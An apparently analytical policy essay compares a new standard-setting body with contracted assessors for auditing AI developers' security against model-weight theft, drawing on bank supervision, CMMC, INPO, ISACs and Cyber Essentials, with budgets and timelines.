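American Banker's *Bank groups warn of regulators' cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that in June 2025, after the OCC breach, bank trade groups asked that regulators meet the same data protection standards as the banks they examine. Applying this rule to AI would be very expensive at the highest security levels. An assessor with a network plan from an SL5 developer would itself need something like SL5 protection. Few audit firms could afford that, and holding less information is much cheaper.

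Under an approach that US bank regulators announced on 16 July 2026, banks identify the requested files they consider highly sensitive, and regulators consider ways to examine them with less copying and storage (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information*, 2026). In a joint statement summarised by the OCC (2026), the regulators also promised to tell a bank about a material breach of its supervisory information within 72 hours, subject to legal considerations. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a framework from the securities industry, suggests letting examiners read files on the firm's own system, over a shared screen or at its offices.

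Banks have an interest in showing examiners less. SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only* argues that fine detail about matters such as cyber defences is often irrelevant to examiners, who should focus on risks such as interest rates. This argument does not apply to AI security, where the assessor's job is to check that detail. An AI assessor should therefore insist on seeing all of it, but accept limits on what it takes away.

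Each safeguard has a price.

| Safeguard | Cost in comparing developers | Cost in public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the developer's premises | The assessor cannot lay two network plans side by side | Evidence stays with the company under examination |
| No stored copies | Nobody can apply a new test to last year's evidence | A disputed finding is hard to reopen |
| Vetted staff in separate teams | No team sees every developer, or even one whole system | Vetting may exclude academics, foreigners and critics |
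| Tiered reports | Customers can compare ratings but not the reasons for them | The public cannot tell whether a rating is generous |

An assessor could recover some of the lost comparison by filling in the same short form for every developer before leaving, recording how many people can copy the weights, how fast data can leave and how long staff take to repair a serious flaw. The form would reveal far less than a network plan. A bad answer would still show a thief a weakness, so the assessor should leave that answer on the developer's premises until the developer has fixed the problem.

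The assessor could also keep the evidence checkable by storing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal a long document's contents. A second assessor could later ask the developer for the file and use the hash to confirm that it was unchanged. The developer might claim to have lost the file, so the contract should count a missing file against the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar rule for companies that refuse access without good reason.

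Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving auditors monitored devices or dividing the work so that different auditors see different parts of a company. If the work is divided, a thief who steals from one auditor gets only part of the information. But serious attacks often combine small weaknesses. Suppose one team finds that a backup server accepts an old password, and another finds that the server can read the model weights. Neither team would see the full danger, so a lead auditor has to see both findings, which makes that person the main target for spies.

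Some tests can run without the developer or the assessor seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried OpenMined software that does this using protected areas of Nvidia chips, though only on small systems outside production. This method suits tests that an assessor can write as a program, but it helps much less with interviewing staff or checking for unlocked doors.

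Tiered disclosure limits who reads the results. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes unclassified ratings, findings that stay confidential to the developer, and classified details of what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full text to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. If a developer failed on the two-person rule, the public might at first learn only that it had failed, while the board would learn which server allowed the bypass. The public could read the explanation after the repair. Outsiders would learn more this way than they do under INPO's system, which keeps ratings confidential.

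At the higher assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body to receive unredacted reports. If that body stored every report, it would become a central target even if separate contractors did the audits. Its inspectors could instead read the reports at each developer's offices. The size of the target therefore depends at least as much on where the reports are stored as on who does the audits.

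### What intelligence agencies know

Government agencies sometimes know about an attack before the victim does. Suppose an agency learns that a foreign intelligence service is bribing the technicians who replace failed chips in data centres. If the agency warned the standard-setter, the standard-setter could respond within weeks by requiring an escort for every technician. Without the warning, it might learn of the method only after a theft.

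The standard-setter needs staff with security clearances (government permission to see classified information) to receive a classified warning in full. Those staff may be unable to tell developers why a rule exists. Developers would then have to pay for a measure without seeing the evidence for it, and outside experts could not judge whether a cheaper one would work. An agency can reduce this problem by declassifying the instruction while keeping its source secret. For example, it could tell developers to escort every technician without revealing who took a bribe.

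Coviello complained in 2011 that agencies tended to classify too much of the information they shared, even about attacks on commercial networks. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends defining the classified tier before the first classified finding, because national security restrictions tend to spread unless someone sets their limits. It also proposes that a small group with security clearances within the intelligence community use threat intelligence to improve the design of tests, but that the government not write the tests itself.

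The body risks becoming what the article calls a "bespoke, intelligence-community subsidiary". An intelligence agency that can withdraw security clearances has some say over who works for the body. The agency may also want to know about a developer's foreign customers, or prefer that a software flaw stay unrepaired because its own spies use it. Allied governments already have reason to doubt an American body funded by industry, and would have more if its rules were based on secret advice.

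A contractor can exchange intelligence with the government without becoming part of it. FireEye took its evidence of the SolarWinds attack to the National Security Agency, whose director later said this helped the agency confirm and uncover more of the attack, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach*. A foreign contractor such as Irregular may have more trouble getting classified information in return. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing some information, and that audits at the highest assurance level may require clearances.

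### Rivals' secrets and reports of break-ins

An assessor could also leak one developer's secrets to another. After seeing how one developer arranges its training cluster, it might unintentionally pass the idea to the next client as advice. The risk is greatest for research secrets, because people can carry them out in memory. A security assessor can avoid seeing most of these secrets, because it needs to test who can open the research files but seldom needs to read them.

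An assessor that has to read developers' secrets can borrow a practice from company mergers. A "clean team" sees both companies' confidential information but takes no part in decisions where it could use that information. An AI assessor's clean team could compare developers' systems while separate staff advised each client. The team would still hold several companies' secrets, so this arrangement protects them better from rivals than from spies.

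Reports of break-ins need different protection because they are useful only if they are shared. Mandia told Congress that companies hesitate to share such information because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity and a falling share price. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for Kevin Mandia, Chief Executive Officer, FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) explained that a security firm typically needs its client's consent before sharing anything. When FireEye chose to share threat information with the government, it normally did so through a paid subscription.

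Companies in other industries exchange warnings about attacks through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The US government began encouraging industries to form them in 1998, and banks, power companies and water utilities each have one. Typically, a member tells the centre's staff about an attack, and the staff send the other members the technical traces to look for, without naming the member that reported it. A marking on the message shows how widely recipients may pass it on.

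RSA used several information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) to spread advice after its breach in 2011. WaterISAC, the centre for water utilities, circulated CISA's notice about the intrusion into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool and reminded members that phone scammers were impersonating CISA employees (*CISA Issues Notification of Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Cybersecurity Intrusion*). An ISAC for AI developers could spread a warning just as quickly. It would need to hold only the traces of attacks, which are much less useful to a thief than full network plans.

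The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies some legal protection for sharing threat information and exempted that sharing from antitrust law. According to Mandia, the act reduced liability without removing it. A company that accidentally included personal information could lose its protection. By 2018, fewer than 300 organisations had joined the government's sharing programme. Congress had set the act to expire in September 2025, and it lapsed that autumn before lawmakers revived it temporarily, so a permanent centre would need a firmer legal basis.

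Mandia recommended copying aviation's safety reporting system, which lets pilots and controllers report problems anonymously and emphasises learning over punishment. Anonymity is much weaker among six developers than among thousands of pilots. A report that mentions an unusual chip or data centre layout could identify the victim to every rival. The centre's staff would have to remove such details, even though some might help other developers recognise the attack.

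Mandia also argued for separate rules on sharing threat information and disclosing incidents. For AI, the centre could tell every developer within hours how an intruder got past a cap on outgoing data, without naming the victim. The law would require the victim to report its name and losses to a government agency. Developers would be more willing to talk to the centre if the law barred the agency from using the centre's records to punish them. The agency would still need to be able to penalise failures that its own inspectors found.

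## Staff, money and time to start

A new body and a contractor would both need people who know how attackers break into networks and how developers train AI models, and few people know both. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving estimates that about 120 people have done significant work, with catastrophic risks in mind, on protecting AI systems from theft, misuse and models that act without permission. Together they do the work of perhaps 40 to 60 full-time workers. About 30 to 40 of the 120 have worked on protecting model weights and research secrets.

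Chaver, who calls the investigation relatively shallow, probably missed unpublished work. Security staff at developers publish little, so the true number may be much higher.

The people in shortest supply are mid-career security engineers from developers, large cloud companies or national security agencies, and engineers who know the chips and systems that AI models run on. Chaver says that people who can write standards and leaders who can start an organisation are also scarce. Research institutes such as RAND are the most mature part of the field. Outside the developers, few organisations turn the institutes' proposals into working technology, so a standard-setter might require devices that nobody sells.

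Security jobs also pay much less outside AI developers than inside them. Most US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, which makes it harder for an office like CAISI to recruit. A body with its own income could pay more, but it would be competing for staff with the companies it assesses.

### Whether a new body adds people or moves them

Suppose a new body has 60 staff, and 25 of them need to know AI infrastructure well. Those 25 equal about half of the full-time workforce in Chaver's estimate. If 15 of them come from developers and existing providers, and 10 come from cloud companies and intelligence agencies, the field gains only 10 people. The other 15 move from defending or testing one company to writing rules for all of them. That may be worthwhile, but a developer that loses its best defender is easier to steal from in the meantime.

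A new body could also get more work out of people already in the field by hiring them full time. If 120 people do the work of 40 to 60 full-time people, many of them spend only part of their time on it. But some of the 120 may have moved on to other work, so nobody knows how much spare time there is.

Contracting also moves staff from one employer to another, because when several developers look for outside assessors at once, the assessors recruit from the same small group. Neither option can expand much without training security engineers who are new to AI, and whoever pays for the training risks losing the engineers to a developer that pays more.

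### A budget for 60 people

The budget below covers a body that writes and revises the standard and assesses six developers, but does not test models. The two highest salaries come from a 2021 forum estimate made in support of spending $100 million a year on information security. The price of a recheck is the low end of what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. The other figures are assumptions.

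| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 senior security and AI engineers | $500,000 each | $5.0 million |
| 30 assessors and engineers | $300,000 each | $9.0 million |
| 20 editors, lawyers and administrators | $150,000 each | $3.0 million |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 25 percent of salaries | $4.25 million |
| Secure offices and an isolated network | As much as six firms spending $2 million each | $12.0 million |
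| Rechecks by outside firms | Two a year at $1 million | $2.0 million |
| Travel, vetting, insurance and legal advice | $50,000 per member of staff | $3.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$38.25 million** |

Pay is the least certain part of the total. If the body had to double every salary to compete with developers, the total would rise to $59.5 million. If it were a federal agency with a $195,000 salary cap, the total would fall to about $30.5 million, but its senior engineers would earn less than half what the table assumes.

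*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes enlarging CAISI, which would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The enlarged centre would cost more because it would test models for catastrophic risks and need secure computing facilities to do so. For comparison, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board budgeted about $400 million for 2025, and NERC, which oversees the electric grid, spends more than $100 million a year, though both deal with far more companies than an AI body would.

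Split among six developers, $38.25 million is about $6.4 million each. That is probably somewhat more than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues think the deepest audits could cost, but it would also pay for writing and revising a standard.

An ordinary security audit is far cheaper. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports that the Pentagon's estimate for certifying a small defence supplier includes only about $31,000 for the assessor. That pays for checking an office network against a published list of requirements, but it is too little to pay for searching a training cluster for unknown ways to copy the weights.

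### Six years of CMMC

The US Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme to check whether its suppliers protect sensitive information. CMMC is the clearest recent case of a new security body that started from nothing alongside private assessors.

The security requirements were older than the programme. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), since 2016 the department has told suppliers that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, to meet 110 requirements. It mostly relied on suppliers to report their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general found that suppliers did not meet the requirements consistently, and Congress told the department to develop a common framework.

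The department established CMMC in 2020. It gave the job of accrediting assessors to a new private nonprofit, the CMMC Accreditation Body, now called The Cyber AB. Under a contract signed in November 2020, the department paid the new body nothing, so it had to raise its own money.

The body had created a conflict of interest before it had accredited anyone, largely because it had work to do and no budget. In September 2020 its website offered sponsorships costing up to $500,000. Critics saw this as "pay to play", because a sponsor might also want accreditation or need a certificate. The body withdrew the offer, and its chairman and another director soon left the board.

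Suppliers, about three-quarters of them small businesses, complained that the programme was complex and costly. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version with three levels. Level 1 requires a yearly self-assessment against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and suppliers with defence-related information need an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which government staff check.

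The department completed the rule for this version in October 2024. The requirement entered contracts on 10 November 2025, five years after the contract with the accreditation body. Suppliers could still assess themselves in the first phase, and compulsory outside assessments were to begin on a large scale a year later.

CMMC had too few assessors for the number of suppliers that needed certification. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that about 80,000 suppliers needed Level 2 certification. CSIS reports that by late 2025 The Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment organisations, with 633 certified assessors. To assess every supplier once in three years, each organisation would have had to complete about 290 assessments a year. Each assessor would have had to complete 42 a year, even if every assessment needed only one assessor.

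Host (2026) reports in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that the number of assessor organisations had reached 103 by May 2026. One executive told Host that only about 1 percent of the companies that needed CMMC Level 2 had it.

A 2025 audit found that the department had also not effectively applied its own procedures for checking assessment organisations before they were authorised, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*, an article on the law firm Wiley's website. A shortage of assessors creates an incentive to authorise them with less scrutiny.

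### The pause of 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program and began a 60-day review. It kept the self-assessments but dropped the plan for outside certification (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Officials cited the cost to small businesses. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause (SC Media, 2026, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*).

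According to CSIS, the Pentagon estimates that a small company's first Level 2 assessment costs about $102,000, of which about $71,000 covers the company's own preparation and time rather than the assessor. That estimate leaves out repairs to a weak network. The Small Business Administration puts the full cost at up to about $594,000, much of which pays for protection that suppliers should have had for years.

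Responses to the review support this reading. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of press reports, says that suppliers often cited software licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion about which information they had to protect. At a House hearing on 18 November, small suppliers again asked for clearer data marking. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that one five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs.

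The pause was still in force at the time of the hearing. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October. Hive Systems says that these included a narrower restart of the second phase, but that the department had approved none of them.

Many suppliers have carried on despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which 78.2 percent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells these assessments, so its respondents may be keener than most. But only 23.3 percent of the large contractors surveyed were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, which suggests that customers can keep some pressure on suppliers when the government eases its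 own requirements.

An AI standard-setter would avoid CMMC's biggest problem, the number of companies. Assigning five assessors to each of six developers would take 30 people instead of thousands. However, those 30 would make up at least half of the full-time workforce that Chaver counted. An AI body would also lack CMMC's biggest advantage, the 110 requirements that NIST had already written, and CMMC took five years even with them.

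### Why the nuclear operators were faster

The nuclear operators founded INPO nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and INPO began evaluating plants in 1980. This was possible because the operators were frightened and could set up and pay for a private institute without waiting for a government rule. The accreditation body behind CMMC was also private, but its certificates meant little until the Defense Department changed its regulations for some 200,000 suppliers.

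INPO could also recruit from the US Navy, which had been training reactor crews for decades, and borrow engineers from the plant operators. Its first president was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. AI security has no equivalent of the nuclear navy. Intelligence agencies employ people who know how states attack, but few of them have run a large training cluster.

Private organisations can also be slow to start. The US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for devices such as home cameras, relies on private administrators and testing laboratories. The government announced it in July 2023, and its rules took effect in August 2024. UL, the company in charge of developing the standards, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the head of the Federal Communications Commission was concerned about its ties to China. Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling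 Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that the commission named a replacement in April 2026 and hopes products will carry the label in 2027. The label's security requirements and testing methods were still unsettled in November 2026.

The planned SAFA could start as fast as INPO did, since three companies can found it by themselves. But it would have binding requirements quickly only if its founders agreed to be bound by them.

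### Setting the timetable against AI forecasts

A body founded in January 2027 would have its first binding requirement in January 2032 if it took as long as CMMC. Forecasts differ on whether that would be too late.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. As of July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050, if it arrives this century. The new requirement would come almost four years after OpenAI's target, nine months before the Metaculus date and 18 years before the expert median.

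OpenAI's date is a company goal for one kind of work, while the experts' date is for a system that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost every job that is not mainly physical. A model can be worth stealing without meeting either description. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, thinks that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

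Starting the body early would be fairly cheap. Ten years of the budget above would cost about $380 million, while the single security measure in the earlier invented example was worth $1 billion to society. But the $380 million excludes what developers would pay for walls, chips and isolated networks. If they built these ten years too soon, much of the equipment would be obsolete by the time they needed it.

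### Whether contractors can begin within weeks

Supporters of contracting argue that an existing firm can start within weeks because it already has staff, insurance and a standard contract. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors within about two months of the White House accord, which gave each company until 31 December to hire an auditor. A good penetration tester could start looking for unpatched servers in January.

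The work that protects weights takes longer to start. A developer aiming for the upper security levels should not let outsiders into its most sensitive systems until they have been vetted, and a US security clearance usually takes months. Testers who have only worked on office networks also have to learn how a training cluster stores checkpoints and moves data between chips. Under CMMC, government staff had to assess each assessment organisation's own systems before The Cyber AB could authorise it. An AI developer that skips this check gets its assessor sooner but knows less about whether the assessor can protect confidential information.

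The assessor also needs a standard. Suppose it takes nine months to found and staff a new body, four months to vet and train assessors, and a year to write a standard. If a suitable standard already exists, the contractor is ready in four months and the new body in thirteen. If the new body has to write the standard first, both are ready after 21 months, because the contractor cannot assess anyone until the standard is written.

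While it waits, the contractor can still gather facts, such as how many copies of the weights exist. So the claim holds for finding faults, but much less well for certifying that a developer has reached SL3 or SL4.

### A national sprint to SL5

A larger proposal would use government money and staff to develop the missing technology. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), Nevo calls for a national programme lasting two to three years. The White House would coordinate it across the defence, energy and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Nevo also co-wrote the RAND report that defined the five levels.

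The programme has five parts. For software, the National Security Agency (NSA) would share its methods for finding flaws in code, and the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and prove that important ones are correct. For hardware, the government would fund tamper-resistant chips and trace where components come from. The third part is screening for developers' staff, which other agencies would develop. The fourth is secure buildings. The fifth combines threat intelligence with quarterly simulated attacks by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. These attacks would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and stolen insider logins, which commercial testers cannot fully imitate.

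A feasibility study would come first, then small pilot sites that run finished models, and then full-scale data centres that the government owns and operates with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. Nevo says the full-scale centres would need "tens of billions in funding" but gives no total for the whole sprint. Even at $20 billion, the centres would cost more than 500 times what the 60-person body would spend in a year.

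The aim is to have the tools ready without forcing developers to use them at once. The SL5 Task Force has a similar aim on a much smaller scale. IST's *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI*, written when the task force was new, gave the goal as enabling developers to deploy SL5 within one to three months of choosing to. The task force now aims for six months.

The sprint would produce secure chips, software and pilot sites that a standard could then require, and few organisations outside the developers are working on these. But it would worsen the shortage of people who can convincingly imitate a foreign intelligence service. They are as scarce as Chaver's engineers, and four exercises a year against several developers would take them away from other work. Nevo does not say whether the government would require developers to adopt the results, pay them to, or let them choose.

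## The two arguments tested, and designs that mix them

### The case for a new body

Supporters of a new body rely on four premises:

1. Developers left alone protect their models too little.
2. The standard needs one author who can see what happens at every developer.
3. No existing provider has both the knowledge and the independence for the job.
4. A new body can gain staff and authority in time.

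Critics of premise 1 can argue that developers have a lot to lose and act quickly when they see a threat. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies then rescheduled the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*.

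But new encryption directly protects the company that installs it, and it probably costs far less than an SL5 data centre. Shortly before that announcement, the Financial Times reported that both companies were at SL3 or slightly below, according to the Greek news site Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). Ladish expected ordinary incentives to take developers about that far. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for the upper security levels, but it only shows that developers need a binding requirement, which a government could impose without creating a new body.

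*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) supports premise 2. It argues that the current way of making AI standards is harmful because they multiply, contradict each other and quickly go out of date, so no auditing method becomes standard.

However, a single author's mistake would bind all six developers at once. RAND's experts disagreed about the higher levels, so it might be wiser to try several standards and keep the best. That works when results are frequent and visible, but thefts of model weights are neither. Suppose three developers follow a standard that leaves each with a 4 percent chance of theft a year, and three follow one that leaves each with a 2 percent chance. Over ten years, the expected number of thefts is 1.2 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. Nobody could tell from such small numbers which standard was better, and the victims might not notice every theft.

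Simulated attacks would produce results much faster, but someone would have to run the same attack on all six developers and compare the outcomes. Premise 2 therefore holds in a narrower form. One organisation has to see the results from all the developers, but it does not also have to employ the assessors.

The Gujarat experiment undermines premise 3. The same audit firms reported more honestly when someone other than the plant chose and paid them, so an existing provider could become more independent if someone else hired it. A new body could also lack independence, as SAFA would if three developers funded it. The knowledge also exists, but in separate places. NIST knows how to write standards, RAND has studied the threat, and penetration testers know how to break in. No organisation has the job of choosing among such providers and paying them, and a small office could do that.

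Any defence of premise 4 has to account for the shortage of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. If CAISI could complete eight evaluations a year and developers released twelve models, four would reach the public without a finished evaluation. A developer could also improve its chances of avoiding a finished evaluation by timing its release for a month when CAISI was busy.

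Supporters can reply that INPO started within a year, and that a body which only writes the standard and appoints assessors might need 20 people instead of 60. But even a smaller body would need authority, which only a legislature or the developers can give it. The White House's draft order failed, and Stan reports that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

Premise 4 matters most, because a body without authority could not fix the problem in premise 1 even if it understood the problem well. It is also the least certain premise, because a body with enough money could eventually hire staff, but the people who could grant it authority have so far not done so.

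### The case for contracting

The argument for existing providers also has four premises:

1. The skills already exist.
2. Contracts start sooner, and the buyer can end them.
3. Competition keeps quality high.
4. The buyer can specify what it wants and check that it got it.

In the podcast by Klonick and colleagues, Vinh Nguyen disputes the idea that the skills are available. He says developers hire the competent auditors and then ask why there are none outside. A supporter of contracting could answer that an outside specialist can spend two months a year at each of six developers, while an employee serves only one. Sharing specialists this way would get more checking out of the few people available. But a new body could also share its own staff among developers, so premise 1 favours contracting mainly at the start and at the lower security levels, where skilled testers are easier to find.

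The early start in premise 2 helps with finding faults but not with certification, which has to wait for a standard. The right to end a contract helps a buyer that wants good work. A government that can drop a careless firm after a year is better off than one with a careless agency it cannot easily close, but a developer could use the same right to drop a careful firm.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends a free market in auditors. Under the White House accord, each developer can choose an auditor who needs no government licence, and the paper argues that this avoids common problems with licensing. Those problems are real, as CMMC had far too few authorised assessors.

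But competition improves only the qualities that buyers can see and want. Payment card assessors competed for clients, and Target still passed an inspection weeks before a huge theft. Cato suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, could also discipline developers by punishing them for breaking their commitments, because those commitments are public. That would work best with specific promises, such as that no employee acting alone can copy the weights. A promise of "robust internal controls" is much harder to disprove, so the threat of FTC action might lead lawyers to recommend vaguer promises.

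Premise 4 is weakest for unknown bypasses, which a contract cannot specify. Planting flaws to test the assessor would help, but a buyer would do this only if it wanted to know how good its assessor was.

The whole case therefore depends on what the buyer rewards. Competition and the right to end a contract make assessors more thorough if the buyer rewards thoroughness, but more lenient if it rewards clean reports. The argument relies most on premise 4, which is also its weakest premise in the present market, where developers usually buy their own audits.

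### Who the buyer is

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has also warned that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Someone other than the developer could pay for the evaluation, but each buyer has its own reasons to want a good or a bad assessment.

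| Buyer | What it could lose in a theft | What it can do after a bad report | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Its own property and business | Repair the fault, or hire another assessor | May prefer a clean report |
| A group of developers | The industry's reputation | Put pressure on the member, or expel it | Reluctant to punish a founder |
| A government | Public safety and national security | Order a repair, if the law allows it | Priorities can change after an election |
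| An insurer | Payouts up to the policy limit | Raise the premium, or refuse cover | Little interest in harm it does not insure |

A developer is a reasonable buyer of security assessments for SL1 to SL3, where most measures pay for themselves. Above SL3, the developer has too little to gain, and an assessor that recommends an expensive measure may not get another contract.

If a group such as SAFA bought the audits, no single developer could dismiss an assessor for a harsh report. But an assessor that annoyed the whole group could lose every client at once. The group might also be strict about controls that its members already have and smaller competitors lack.

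A government can regulate assessments without becoming the buyer. Under CMMC, the Pentagon required certificates, but suppliers chose and paid their own assessors. California has taken a similar approach with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators. These laws could help a developer avoid an incompetent assessor, but as Jefferson Public Radio describes them, they leave the choice to the developer. To become the buyer, a government would have to pick the firm and pay it, perhaps with money from a levy on developers. It would then be the best buyer for SL4 and SL5, because it is responsible for the people whom a theft would harm.

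An insurer loses money when a client's defences fail, so it has a reason to pay for security, but it may have even less to lose than the developer. In the earlier hypothetical example, cutting the probability of theft by one percentage point was worth $100 million to the developer. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million would save only $5 million on average. That might pay for a few audits, but not for an isolated network. If a law made developers liable for the harm to others and required $20 billion of cover, the insurer's saving would rise to $200 million, assuming any insurer would sell such a large policy.

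Some proposals separate the organisation that pays for an audit from the one that chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, pool fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. This resembles the system that worked in Gujarat. But paying the fees would be voluntary, so the developers most in need of an audit could stay out.

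Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, considers regulatory markets, in which developers buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. The government sets the results that regulators must deliver and can withdraw the licence of any that fail. Regulators still compete for developers' business, but they risk losing their licence if they are too lenient. For theft, however, the government would have to judge regulators by simulated attacks, because real thefts are too rare to show which regulators are doing badly.

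### Cyber Essentials

Different organisations can divide the four tasks between them, as they have for more than ten years under Cyber Essentials, the British certificate for basic computer defences. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a public authority, owns the technical requirements. A private partner, IASME, runs the scheme under contract and licenses the firms that certify applicants. By 2024 there were more than 340 of these firms, with over 900 assessors.

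The five requirements cover firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user accounts and protection against malicious software. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains why there are only five. The scheme's designers assumed an attacker who comes in over the internet with publicly known tools. Outside experts suggested many more controls, but the designers kept the original five after considering whether each addition would make a real difference against that attacker and what it would cost the organisations that had to adopt it.

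For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certifier verifies its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing of a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. Much of the pressure to get one comes from buyers. In a survey for the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which consultants produced for DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, the most common main reason for joining was a requirement in government contracts, given by 35 percent of certified organisations.

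The evaluation brings together several kinds of evidence on whether the scheme works, and the NCSC has published some further figures.

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical test from 2015, cited by DSIT | The controls dealt with 99 percent of vulnerabilities open to attack from the internet | Does not show whether certified organisations keep the controls in place |
| Insurance claims in 2022, cited by DSIT | 80 percent fewer claims than among uncertified organisations with the same policy | Careful organisations may be more likely to get certified |
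| Later insurance data from the NCSC | Certified organisations were 92 percent less likely to claim | Same problem, and the data come from the company behind the scheme's free insurance |
| A wealth manager's 2,800 partner firms, described by the NCSC | About 80 percent fewer incidents after it asked them to get Cyber Essentials Plus | One company's experience, which other changes may have affected |
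| Survey of 606 current and former certificate holders, by DSIT | 82 percent were confident that the controls protect them | The 516 organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security |

A large gap like the one in the insurance figures could appear even if certification changed nothing. Suppose a careful organisation has a 1 percent chance of making a claim in a year and a careless one has a 5 percent chance. If every certified organisation is careful but only a quarter of the others are, the others average 4 percent. Certified organisations would then make 75 percent fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect. The technical test gives some reason to think that part of the real gap comes from the controls, but nobody has measured how much.

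The survey also shows why a short list of specific requirements is useful. Among 53 organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42 percent said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company can pass an audit of how it manages security and still lack basic protection.

But just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1 percent of those eligible, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. A voluntary standard can therefore be well drafted, with plenty of certifiers and strong government support, and still reach very few organisations.

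The five controls would do little to protect an AI developer, because they are designed for attackers close to SL1. The division of tasks is more useful. A public authority can control the standard while firms that sell assessments supply only the assessors. But Cyber Essentials lets applicants choose and pay their certifiers, which is riskier for AI. Anyone rechecking a certifier's work can easily see whether a laptop has the latest updates, but it is hard to tell whether the certifier was too lenient when searching for unknown bypasses. Ten of the 33 certificate holders that the consultants interviewed also said their certifier regularly gave them useful advice. A small business may welcome that, but an AI developer's assessor should not be judging its own advice.

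### Separate money for separate functions

The Council on Foreign Relations article by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy proposes dividing the work by function and funding each function separately.

| Function | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications, which define "safe" and "tested" | People independent of AI companies | Only sources outside the industry |
| Infrastructure, meaning shared testing tools | An engineering group such as MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks | AI companies |
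| Evaluation | Public-interest institutions, such as RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group | No single source named, but the companies' money would come with access and last several years |

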